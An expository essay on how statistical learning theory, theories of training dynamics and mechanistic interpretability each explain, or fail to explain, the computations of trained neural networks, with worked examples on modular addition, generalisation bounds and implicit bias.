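# What theories of generalisation and mechanism explain about the inference that trained neural networks perform

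## What would count as explaining a trained network's inference?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts the weights a little at a time until the function gives good answers on a collection of examples. Then they freeze the weights and put the function to use. Chatbots, image classifiers and programs that predict the shapes of proteins are all made this way. Nobody writes the steps the finished network takes from input to answer, so anyone who wants to know them has to work them out afterwards.

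Three fields of research bear on the problem. Statistical learning theory studies when a network will do well on data outside its training set. Theories of training address which solution training reaches, out of the many that would fit the examples. Mechanistic interpretability directly studies the mechanisms inside a trained network. A result in any of these fields can be correct and important and still leave most of the computation unexplained, so we first need to separate the different things one might want explained.

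### How a network computes

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define it as a function that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a fixed activation function. A common activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 1, inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so the neuron outputs 3. Inputs of 1 and 4 give −1, so it outputs 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. The architecture fixes the number of neurons and their connections, and each setting of the weights then determines one function. A forward pass runs an input through all the layers in order, and the numbers computed inside the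 network along the way are its activations.

Training requires a measure of failure. This is the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs on the training data depart from the right ones. The usual procedure for lowering it is gradient descent, which works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves each weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. With $\theta$ for the full list of weights and $L(\theta)$ for the loss, one step is

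$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)}),$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient, the list of those rates of change, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training starts from random weights and repeats the step many times, usually on a small random batch of examples each time.

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begins by replacing each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its own output to it, so the stream accumulates the results of the computation so far. A layer has two parts:

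- Attention moves information between positions. At each position, several attention heads score the current and earlier positions, take an average of information from them weighted by those scores, and add the result to the stream.
- The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It feeds the stream into a wide row of neurons like the one described above and adds a weighted sum of their outputs back in.

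After the last layer, the network converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token it could produce next. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate text before its answer, therefore adds both forward passes and text on which the answer can depend, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

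### Two senses of "inference"

For language models, Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines inference as using a trained model to generate a response to a prompt, and warns that statisticians use the word differently. Engineers use it for the computation by which a trained network with fixed weights turns an input into an output. Statisticians and philosophers use it for drawing conclusions that go beyond the available data, which is unambiguously called "inductive inference".

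Training is inductive inference, since it goes from a finite set of examples to a function that covers every possible input. Engineers use "inference" to mean running the trained network, even if the network only looks up a stored answer. Both kinds can happen at once, as when a language model uses forward passes to infer a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The distinction still matters because a proof that a network's conclusions are likely to be right is a result about inductive inference, and it need not include any facts about how the network computes them.

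### One function, several algorithms

In addition modulo 5, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 5, so 4 + 3 gives 2. Inputs from 0 to 4 form 25 possible pairs. One machine could store all 25 answers in a table and look up the right one. Another could add the two numbers and subtract 5 if the sum is 5 or more. Both machines compute the same function, or mapping from inputs to outputs, but they use different algorithms, or sequences of steps. Someone who sees only the inputs and outputs cannot tell which machine is which, even after checking all 25 pairs.

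The difference matters when the inputs change. Given 7 and 9, the adding machine gets 16 and reduces it to 1, while the table has no row for 7. So someone who knows the algorithm can predict what will happen in cases nobody has tried.

Mistakes can make behaviour more informative by giving clues about a system's algorithm that error-free performance would not. Language models with an added system for images reliably find an object that differs from its surroundings in one striking respect. When only a combination of features marks the target (a red circle among red squares and blue circles), their accuracy falls as the number of distracting objects rises. Ku and colleagues take this as a sign that the models process many objects in parallel and that the representations of similar objects interfere with one another. That inductive inference is reasonable, but it only narrows the possibilities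 to a family of algorithms.

### Four questions

Suppose we train a network on 20 of the 25 pairs and hold back the other 5. Each missing pair could have any of five answers, so $5^5 = 3{,}125$ functions fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is addition modulo 5. The same holds for real data sets. There are always classifiers that fit the given data perfectly but behave differently on unseen cases (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn 2026, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*). A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer some of these functions over others.

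One can now ask four things about the trained network:

1. How many errors should we expect on new data?
2. Which function did the network learn?
3. By what algorithm does it compute that function?
4. Why did training produce that algorithm?

In statistical learning theory, the true risk of a classifier is the probability that it gets a randomly drawn case wrong, the training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong, and the generalisation gap is the difference between the two. The theory assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. If all 25 pairs are equally likely, a network that gets all 20 training pairs right and one of the other five wrong has a training error of zero and a true risk of 4%.

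That figure does not determine which function the network computes. The one mistake could fall on any of five pairs and take any of four wrong values, so twenty different functions fit the training data and have a true risk of exactly 4%. If we learn that the network gets all 25 pairs right, we know the function, but not whether the network computes it with a table or a rule. If we also learn that it uses a rule, we still do not know why gradient descent found one, when a table would have fit the training data equally well.

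Reasoning in the other direction is easier, because a complete description of the algorithm determines the function, and the function and the distribution of inputs together determine the expected errors. If researchers had such descriptions for large networks, they would not need a separate theory to answer the statistical question. They do not have them, which is largely why people try to bound a network's errors without examining its internal workings.

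### Marr's levels

Cognitive scientists ran into a similar problem with the human mind, and many adopted the three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that reach or approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns their physical realisation. For a language model, Ku and colleagues place the training objective at the computational level and the individual weights, neurons and circuits at the implementation level.

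"By what algorithm?" is a question at Marr's algorithmic level, but anyone answering it must also show where in the network the steps take place, which connects the answer to the implementation. "Which function?" belongs near the computational level, although the function that a network ended up computing may differ from the problem that engineers trained it to solve.

In a 2024 experiment recounted by Ku and colleagues, McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. They expected a model trained to predict the next token to do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness should not matter. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, a number people write less often. The function it had learned was therefore not counting. The researchers predicted this effect from the training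 objective alone, which supports the use of analysis at the computational level, but the result does not show which steps inside the model produced the wrong totals.

Marr's scheme has no natural place for the expected number of errors or for the history of how an algorithm came about. Some writers do apply the levels to the learning process. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this reading, in which "the algorithm" is the learning algorithm and the implementation is the choice of architecture and optimiser. The paper adds that without some interpretation of a trained network's internals, the only algorithm anyone can name for it is the forward pass.

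A list of every multiplication that a network performs on the inputs 4 and 3 would be a correct explanation of its output but close to useless, because a reader might still not know whether the network was adding or looking something up. An explanation has to be more abstract than the list of weights and yet good enough to predict what the network will do. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) propose a standard of this kind in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, where someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. The prediction criterion is very demanding, but the practical one is much weaker, since an engineer can sometimes steer a network while knowing very little of its algorithm.

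### Two kinds of opacity

Philosophers of science call these difficulties opacity, and Stein and Raidl distinguish two kinds. Prediction opacity is our ignorance of what patterns in the world the trained function encodes, which roughly covers the questions about function and algorithm. Learning opacity roughly covers the question of why training produced what it did, because it is our failure to understand how the weights evolve during training and the phenomena that result.

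Neither kind comes from a lack of access. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that a network is fully transparent as mathematics, but holds that we cannot know which algorithm it implements, because the algorithm developed on its own during training. That conclusion is too strong. An algorithm that nobody designed is unknown at first, but researchers can sometimes work it out, as they did for a small transformer trained on modular addition that Sharkey and colleagues cite.

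There is less agreement about training. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), nothing about how people train networks is mysterious, and students in a first course often write the procedure themselves. That is true of the procedure, but Stein and Raidl are concerned with the course that training takes when someone runs it. They compare a network in training to other complex systems in which a small change at the start can lead to a very different outcome, as with a ball on the ridge of a roof. They trace learning opacity to training's sensitivity to the initial weights, its sensitivity to the training data, and feedback in the updates. They suspect that some of the opacity will never go away, because these properties are fundamental to how networks learn.

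Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, start from much the same facts but are far more hopeful. Experimenters can record every weight, activation and gradient, so Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity. They think that training nonetheless has regularities that a quantitative theory, which they call learning mechanics, can capture. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because sensitivity to starting conditions is a good reason to doubt that anyone will forecast individual weights but a weaker reason to doubt forecasts of averages and other coarse quantities, which are what Simon and colleagues mainly hope to predict. Whether an algorithm is coarse enough to predict in this way is an open question. Simon and colleagues expect that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning without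 help from interpretability.

### Three ways of looking inside

Sharkey and colleagues describe a three-step procedure for finding an algorithm in a trained network. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. The parts may be neurons, attention heads or features. A feature is a property that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space rather than as a single neuron. For all of these parts, researchers rely on three basic operations, and the two machines for addition modulo 5 show what each operation can establish.

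To build a probe, researchers record a network's activations on many inputs and train a second model, usually a very simple one, to predict some property from them. In the adding machine, a probe for the total would find 7 when the inputs are 4 and 3. It might also find 7 in the table machine, which never adds anything. That machine has to hold a row number and a column number, and a probe that adds the two will recover the total exactly. So a successful probe shows that information is available, but not whether the network uses it. Ku and colleagues likewise argue that, in language models, finding a pattern in the activations is a necessary first step, but only an intervention can show that the pattern has a causal role.

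In ablation, a researcher deletes a component, typically by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and looks at what goes wrong. If we remove one entry from the table, the table machine fails on one pair. If we remove the subtraction step from the adding machine, it fails on every pair whose total is 5 or more, which is 10 of the 25. The two machines behave identically when intact, but one deletion in each is enough to tell them apart. Ablation shows that a component matters for certain inputs, but not what information the component carries.

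In activation patching, or patching, the researcher stores an activation from a network's run on one input and substitutes it for the corresponding activation during a run on a different input. In the adding machine, the inputs 4 and 4 give a total of 8. If we insert that 8 during the run on 4 and 3, the output should change from 2 to 3, although the inputs stay the same. The hypothesis that this location holds the total predicts this change, so patching tests what the location holds as well as whether it matters. The table machine has no total to replace, so we cannot run this test on it.

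## Do generalisation bounds say how a network reaches its answers?

A generalisation bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on how much worse a classifier does on new data than on its training data. This limit has a small probability of failing, because the training sample may be unrepresentative by chance.

Suppose someone fixes a classifier before testing it on $n$ independent examples. Its measured error then estimates its true risk in the way a survey estimates a population average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that the true risk exceeds the measured error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 10,000 examples, the chance that the true risk is more than two percentage points above the measured error is at most about 0.03%.

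A trained network does not meet this condition. Training searched through a vast number of functions and picked one because it did well on these very examples. A valid bound therefore has to hold for every function that the search might have returned. The simplest remedy is to divide the permitted failure probability, $\delta$, among all of them. We fix a code before training in which each classifier is a string of bits and no valid string is the beginning of another. A classifier with a description of $K$ bits gets the share $\delta \cdot 2^{-K}$, and in a code of this kind the shares never add up to more than $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to that share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for all classifiers at once,

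$$\text{true risk} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a billion training examples and $\delta$ = 1%, a model that compresses to 8 million bits (one megabyte) has a square-root term of 0.053, so its true risk is at most about 5 percentage points above its training error. For a model that compresses to 8 billion bits, the term is 1.67. No error rate can exceed 1, so this bound is true but useless, or "vacuous". The formula does not include the number of weights, so a huge network gets a good bound if it compresses well.

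### Why the older bounds failed

The bounds that dominated learning theory until the 2010s depend on the model class, the set of all functions an architecture can express. A class has uniform convergence if, given enough data from any source, training error is close to true risk for every function in the class at once. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, a class has this property exactly when its capacity is finite, and the guarantee gets weaker as capacity grows. For problems with two labels, the usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. This can be very different from the number of parameters. For example, the class of sine curves whose only parameter is frequency has infinite VC dimension.

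In 2016 Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that seriously undermined this programme. They trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with the labels replaced by random ones. The networks reached nearly zero training loss, and took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. They could also fit images made of noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network matched the random labels on 95.2% of its training images. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, an online essay, describes the experiment in detail.

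When labels are assigned at random from ten equally likely classes, no network can do better than 90% error on new images. A network that fits these labels perfectly therefore has a generalisation gap of 90 percentage points. Any valid bound that depends only on the architecture and training procedure must be at least that large. Neither changed between the two runs, so the bound is the same for the network trained on true labels.

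In this experiment gradient descent reached functions that fit noise, so we can't assume that it only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class. The usual restraints on training (weight decay, dropout and data augmentation) could not account for the results either, since Zhang and colleagues' networks still did well on real images without them. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter went further and argued that uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalisation in deep learning at all.

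Sterkenburg and colleagues show why bounds on the gap between training error and true risk are a poor tool for networks that fit noisy data perfectly. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, even the best possible classifier has a true risk of 10%. A network that fits every training label has zero training error, so its gap is at least 10 percentage points however much data it has seen.

Such networks can still predict well, which theorists call benign overfitting. Bartlett and colleagues worked out how this can happen in linear regression with very many features. The fitted function is the sum of a smooth part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which makes the function fit the noisy training points but barely affects predictions elsewhere.

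Double descent is a related surprise. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises, as textbooks describe. Once the model is larger than it needs to be to fit all its training data, the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues drew attention to the effect in 2019, in both decision trees and neural networks, though physicists had described it thirty years earlier.

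### Bounds computed from the trained network

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this required a new theory. The description-length bound is decades old and does not penalise a large model class. It only requires that the function found by training has a short description. To compute the bound, Wilson suggests training a network by any method, measuring its training error and the size of its compressed file, and putting both numbers into the formula.

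The random-label experiment is a good check on the bound. A network that has memorised random labels must contain them, and each label, chosen from ten, takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. So $K$ is at least about $3.3n$, and the square root is at least about 1.07 however large $n$ is, which makes the bound vacuous, as it should be. With true labels the file can be far smaller, and the bound can be informative. Wilson reports that Dziugaite and Roy found this contrast in 2017 on images of handwritten digits.

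They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which extends the same idea to a probability distribution $Q$ over networks. It replaces the length of the description with the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which measures how much $Q$ differs from a distribution $P$ chosen before training. If a whole region of weight settings works equally well, the weights can be described less precisely, which takes fewer bits. This is one reason theorists connect generalisation with flat minima, places where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. The connection is loose, since rewriting the same function with different weights can change how flat its minimum is.

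Wilson fits a polynomial of order 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, to show that the behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks. The polynomial can fit pure noise exactly, yet if the data lie near a simple curve, it uses mostly the low-order terms and predicts well. Wilson explains double descent similarly. Among models large enough to fit the training data, the larger ones often compress better after training, so their bounds improve as their test error falls.

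Some of the resulting bounds are fairly tight. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues proved that, with 95% confidence, a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. To get bounds that tight, researchers had to alter training heavily so that the network would compress. The bounds therefore apply to a somewhat different network from the one an engineer would have trained.

The first bounds for language models had the same drawback. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) covered models with over 800 million weights and treated each document as one example. With relatively few examples, the models had to be compressed so much that the one with the best bound wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) instead treated each token as an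 example, using an inequality that does not require tokens to be independent. They could then certify publicly available models after only rounding the weights. The table gives their upper limits on the average number of bits a model needs to encode the next token and on the share of tokens for which its top guess is wrong.

| Model | Bits per token, at most | Top guess wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|
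| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 774 million weights | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| *Random guessing, GPT-2's vocabulary* | *15.62* | *99.99%* |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| *Random guessing, LLaMA 2's vocabulary* | *14.97* | *99.99%* |

All the models do far better than guessing, but within each family the bound gets worse as the model gets larger, because the formula adds a term that grows with file size. At two bits per weight, the largest LLaMA 2 takes about 140 billion bits, so with 1.2 trillion tokens the term adds roughly 20 percentage points to the bound on its error. For the smallest, it adds only about 6. The order of the bounds therefore partly reflects file size and is not a reliable ranking of the models. Simon and colleagues do not want worst-case guarantees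 of this kind from their learning mechanics.

These bounds also cover only new continuations of contexts that already occurred in the data, not new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts have a wide range of plausible continuations, so memorising the ones in the data would not be enough. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation between it and accuracy on other tasks. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only a few models in one family.

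One of their comparisons comes close to addressing what the models compute. They trained versions of GPT-2 that were given only the last few tokens, and compared them with Markov chains, which are tables of how often each token follows a given short sequence. The best bound for a Markov chain was 10.5 bits per token, and with four tokens of context it worsened to 22.4 because the table had grown so large. GPT-2's bound was 7.9 with four tokens, so it had found a much more compact way to predict than storing the counts. With 1,024 tokens, its bound was 7.6. Because the bound barely changes between four tokens of context and 1,024, it gives very little information about what the model does with the earlier text.

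### Does a short description explain success?

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the compression bounds are valid but doubt that they explain why networks generalise. The length of a description depends on the language used, and the bound is tight only if functions that are short in the chosen language happen to fit the data. They argue that this is a substantial assumption about the learning problem and that appealing to Occam's razor does not justify it.

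*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example of how much depends on the language. In arithmetic modulo 19, an unknown function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is $f(x) = x$, from the family $a_1x + a_0$. But $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$, from the family $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, also fits. Each family has 361 members, so a code built for either family can describe any of its members in about 8.5 bits. The theorem therefore gives the same gap for both functions, provided that the family was chosen in advance, even though they map 0 to different values. Someone who chooses the wrong family will usually find out, because no member will fit the training data well. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that theory can rule out overfitting or underfitting in advance, but not both.

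This objection does not affect the guarantee for an already trained network, which follows from the network's measured training error and file size without assuming that the world is simple. But the objection does show that the bound is an incomplete explanation, because the bound does not explain why short descriptions fit real data or why gradient descent finds them. Wilson answers that networks and natural data share a bias towards low complexity and that this bias is stronger in larger networks, but calls the reason for the effect of size an open question.

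### A theory that follows the training run

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) try to explain generalisation by tracking how training changes a network's outputs. They collect the outputs on all the training examples into one vector. Let $J_S$ be the matrix of how strongly each of these outputs responds to each weight. Gradient descent uses its transpose, $J_S^{\top}$, to turn errors in the outputs into changes in the weights. Some patterns of error lead to large changes and others to none.

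Adding up these effects over a whole training run divides the possible patterns of error into a "signal channel" of patterns that training reduced and a "reservoir" of patterns that it never reduced. Litman and Guo prove that errors in the reservoir have no effect on the network's output for any other input, because these errors never moved the weights and training can change the output on a new input only by moving the weights.

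The paper goes too far in presenting this as an explanation of benign overfitting, with noise trapped where it can do no harm. By definition, training does not reduce the errors in the reservoir, whereas in benign overfitting the network has fitted the noise completely. Fitted noise is in the signal channel, so if it is harmless, there must be another reason. The paper's appendix gives a formula for the damage from fitted noise, based on how strongly each fitted pattern carries over to the test inputs, but the formula assumes that the response table stays fixed during training.

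A second theorem, about the signal channel, shows that for squared loss the total change in the test outputs is a fixed linear function of the total change in the training outputs, even if the network's internal features change a great deal. In a test run where the matrix $J_SJ_S^{\top}$ moved by up to 4.8 times its initial size, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 16.5%. The linear function depends on how the test outputs responded to the weights throughout the run, so the theorem relates the two changes only after the fact and can't be used to forecast test performance from the architecture and the data.

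Litman and Guo also argue that training on small random batches suppresses noise within the signal channel. A real pattern pushes the weights in the same direction across batches, so its effect grows in proportion to training time. Chance features of individual examples push in varying directions, so their effect grows only with the square root of training time.

The main theorems treat training as a continuous flow and require the network's outputs to vary smoothly with its weights. This strictly excludes neurons that turn negative numbers into zero, because their response has a kink. The result about noise also requires that swapping training examples hardly changes the gradient. Its cleanest form needs batches that are independent of earlier training, which is no longer true once training reuses examples.

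Most of the experiments test a training rule derived from the theory. The rule updates a weight only if the examples in a batch push it consistently enough in one direction. With this rule, a small transformer learning division modulo 97 reached 95% accuracy on unseen cases after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard optimiser. When Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, was tuned on human preferences with 30% deliberately reversed, the rule raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.1%. These results show that the rule is useful on small models and noisy data, but they are weaker evidence that the theory explains why ordinary training generalises.

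*On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) extends the framework and proves a limit on it. Knowing exactly how the training outputs evolve is not, in general, enough to determine whether or when a network will generalise, and the same run can succeed on one distribution of new inputs and fail on another. Amir also constructs a system in which test accuracy stays at zero long after the training loss is low, then jumps to 100% in an arbitrarily short time. The system's features never change during this process. The jump occurs because a slowly learned component moves all the test cases across the decision boundary at nearly the same moment. A sudden improvement on new data therefore does not prove that a network has switched to a new algorithm.

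### The same certificate for different algorithms

For addition modulo 1,000, we can again compare a machine that adds with one that looks up answers in a table. The table has a million entries of about 10 bits each, so its file is about 10 million bits long. If the adding program takes 200 bits and both machines have answered a million randomly drawn training pairs without error, then with $\delta$ = 5% the formula limits the adding machine's true risk to 0.8% and the table's to 186%, which is vacuous.

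The bound applies to both algorithms, because the theorem concerns only the function they compute and accepts any description of that function in the agreed code. The 200-bit program describes the table machine's answers perfectly, so the limit of 0.8% holds for the table machine too. A short description shows that the function has regularity, but not that the network uses that regularity in its computation. In practice the description is not even a readable program. The compressed copy of LLaMA 2 is a list of rounded weights, and its algorithm is as hard to find there as in the original.

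Some bounds use quantities from inside the network, so they are the obvious candidates for a counterexample. Norm-based bounds use the overall size of the weights. Margin-based bounds use how far the score for the right answer exceeds the highest score for a wrong one, usually together with the norms. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, these bounds use the trained network's norm to pick out a class of functions, then apply uniform convergence to the whole class, and the results are typically vacuous for networks that fit their training data perfectly. A norm can be misleading even as a rough guide to generalisation. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of digits, a linear classifier had a larger norm but a lower test error.

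Even a tight norm bound would not identify the algorithm a network uses. Consider the earlier neuron that turns the inputs 3 and 4 into 3. If we multiply its weights and bias by 10, it outputs 30. If we also divide its outgoing weights by 10, every later value in the network stays the same, and so does the sequence of steps, but the norm changes. Many weight settings also share any given norm and margin, and nothing guarantees that they compute their answers in the same way. A small norm can exclude some algorithms, such as those that need very large weights, but it is a single number summarising millions of weights and does not reveal which components interact or what information passes between them. Researchers could tie a bound to an algorithm by first working out the mechanism and then proving how accurate it is, but their knowledge of the algorithm would then come from studying the mechanism.

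## Which of the functions that fit the data does training choose?

Many settings of the weights fit the same training data equally well, and a generalisation bound does not explain why training ends at a particular one. The choice has to come from the architecture, the starting weights and how gradient descent changes them. Theorists call this preference implicit bias because it is not part of the training objective.

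Suppose a model with two weights outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and target 5. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ fits. The gradient is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so gradient descent from (0, 0) can only move along that direction, and it stops at (1, 2), the shortest weight vector that fits. From (3, 0) it would stop at (3.4, 0.8), which also fits but is longer. Likewise, in linear regression with any number of weights, gradient descent from zero ends at the solution with the smallest norm.

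### Classifiers with the widest margin

Classification is different because the loss usually has no minimum. A linear classifier predicts the class from the sign of a score $w \cdot x$. If some $w$ classifies every training example correctly, the data are linearly separable, and making that $w$ longer keeps reducing the usual logistic loss. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, but only their direction affects the predictions.

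Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction gradient descent approaches. With labels $y_n$ of 1 or −1, after $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_n\,(w \cdot x_n) \ge 1 \text{ for all } n,$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

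This happens because an example that the classifier gets right with score $m$ pulls on the weights with a strength of roughly $e^{-m}$. An example with a score of 5 pulls about 148 times as hard as one with a score of 10. After the weights grow tenfold, the scores are 50 and 100, and the ratio is about $5 \times 10^{21}$. In the end, only the examples nearest the boundary influence its direction.

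The theorem requires separable data, a linear classifier, a loss with an exponential tail and a small enough learning rate. It holds for any starting weights, and *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out that this differs from regression. Convergence is extremely slow. The distance to the limiting direction typically shrinks like $1/\log t$, so halving it can require increasing the number of steps from a thousand to a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly an increase in the norm of the weights, with a slow rotation towards the maximum-margin direction. This slow rotation may be why test accuracy can keep improving long after the training error has reached zero.

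The bias also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues note that it is different for adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. Training that changes one weight at a time maximises the margin when the length of $w$ is measured as the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

In 2020 Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. According to *Position* (2026), they also saw margins keep growing on small image data sets after the networks had fitted the training examples. The theorem for deep networks is weaker because it only guarantees a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, and other directions may have a wider margin.

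### Strong patterns first

Some of the clearest results about the order of learning come from deep linear networks, which are too simple for practical use. These networks multiply their input by several matrices in turn, with no activation function between them. A single matrix could compute the same function, so the extra layers don't expand what the network can express, but they do change how it learns.

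Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case with two layers of weights. They assumed inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The correlations between inputs and outputs then split into separate components, each of which links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs with some strength $s$. Let $a$ be the amount of a component that the network has learned so far, which is the product of its weight in the first layer and its weight in the second. In suitable units of time,

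$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a), \qquad t_{\text{half}} = \frac{1}{2s}\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0},$$

where $a_0$ is the starting value and $t_{\text{half}}$ is the time at which $a$ reaches $s/2$. The factor $a$ on the right appears because the gradient for each layer's weight is proportional to the weight in the other layer. While both are tiny, neither moves quickly. From a starting value of 0.001, a component with $s = 4$ reaches half its final size at about $t = 1.04$, and one with $s = 1$ at about $t = 3.45$.

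With only one layer, the equation would be $da/dt = s - a$, and both components would reach half their final values at about $t = 0.69$. The table shows how much of each component the network has learned at different times.

| Time | Two layers, $s = 4$ | Two layers, $s = 1$ | One layer, either strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% | 95% |
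| 4 | 100% | 75% | 98% |

Every column has the same data, loss and available functions, so the marked separation in time comes from the second layer.

The formula also assumes that the starting weights are aligned with the components, which keeps the components from interfering. In simulations, networks with small random starting weights stayed close to the formula. A network with a nonlinear activation did too on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task. Their training data were 32 items with features generated from a branching tree. They connect the results with earlier work on how infants learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

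If the middle layer is wide enough, the network eventually learns every component, so the order in which it learns them doesn't affect where training ends in this case. The order does matter if training stops early or the middle layer is too narrow, because the network then keeps only the strongest components. It can also matter when the data leave part of the function undetermined. Simon and colleagues list several things that strengthen the preference for a few strong components, including small starting weights, greater depth and noise from small batches. Some theorists think this preference helps generalisation because real patterns tend to be strong and noise weak, but that depends on the data.

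### Low frequencies first

Networks also tend to fit the part of a function that varies slowly with the input (the low-frequency part) before the part that varies rapidly (the high-frequency part). Two research groups reported this tendency, called spectral bias, in 2019.

The precise theory covers linearised networks. These replace the network $f(x;\theta)$ by a first-order approximation around its starting weights $\theta_0$:

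$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) \cdot (\theta - \theta_0).$$

The approximation can still be a complicated function of the input, but it is linear in the weights, so training reduces to a kind of linear regression. The neural tangent kernel, $K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$, governs this regression. It measures how much a weight update that raises the output on $x$ also raises it on $x'$.

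Under squared loss, the error splits into patterns that shrink independently, each at a rate given by an eigenvalue of the kernel. For ordinary architectures and evenly spread inputs, smoother patterns generally have larger eigenvalues. If a smooth pattern has eigenvalue 1 and a jagged one has eigenvalue 0.01, the smooth one halves by $t = 0.69$ and the jagged one by $t = 69$.

This ordering comes from the architecture and the starting weights, which determine the kernel. The preference for slow variation makes some functions harder to learn, such as whether a whole number is odd, which changes at every step along the number line, when the network is given only the number's size.

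### Lazy and rich training

Linearisation is a good approximation only if the weights barely move, and whether they do depends on the scale of the network's output. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. A multiplier $\alpha$ scales the average of the 200 neurons' contributions. When $\alpha = 30$, the average has to rise by only 1/30 to raise the output by 1, and the loss falls although the weights hardly change. When $\alpha = 0.1$, the average has to rise by 10 for the same effect. The weights then grow a great deal, and the neurons turn towards the directions used by the three neurons they are imitating.

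These two regimes are called lazy and rich. In the lazy regime, many tiny changes to the weights add up to a large change in the output, but each hidden neuron responds to each input almost as it did before training, so the network's internal representations stay close to the random ones it started with. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change those responses, which is necessary for learning features. Very wide networks can be in either regime, depending on how the starting weights and learning rates scale with width.

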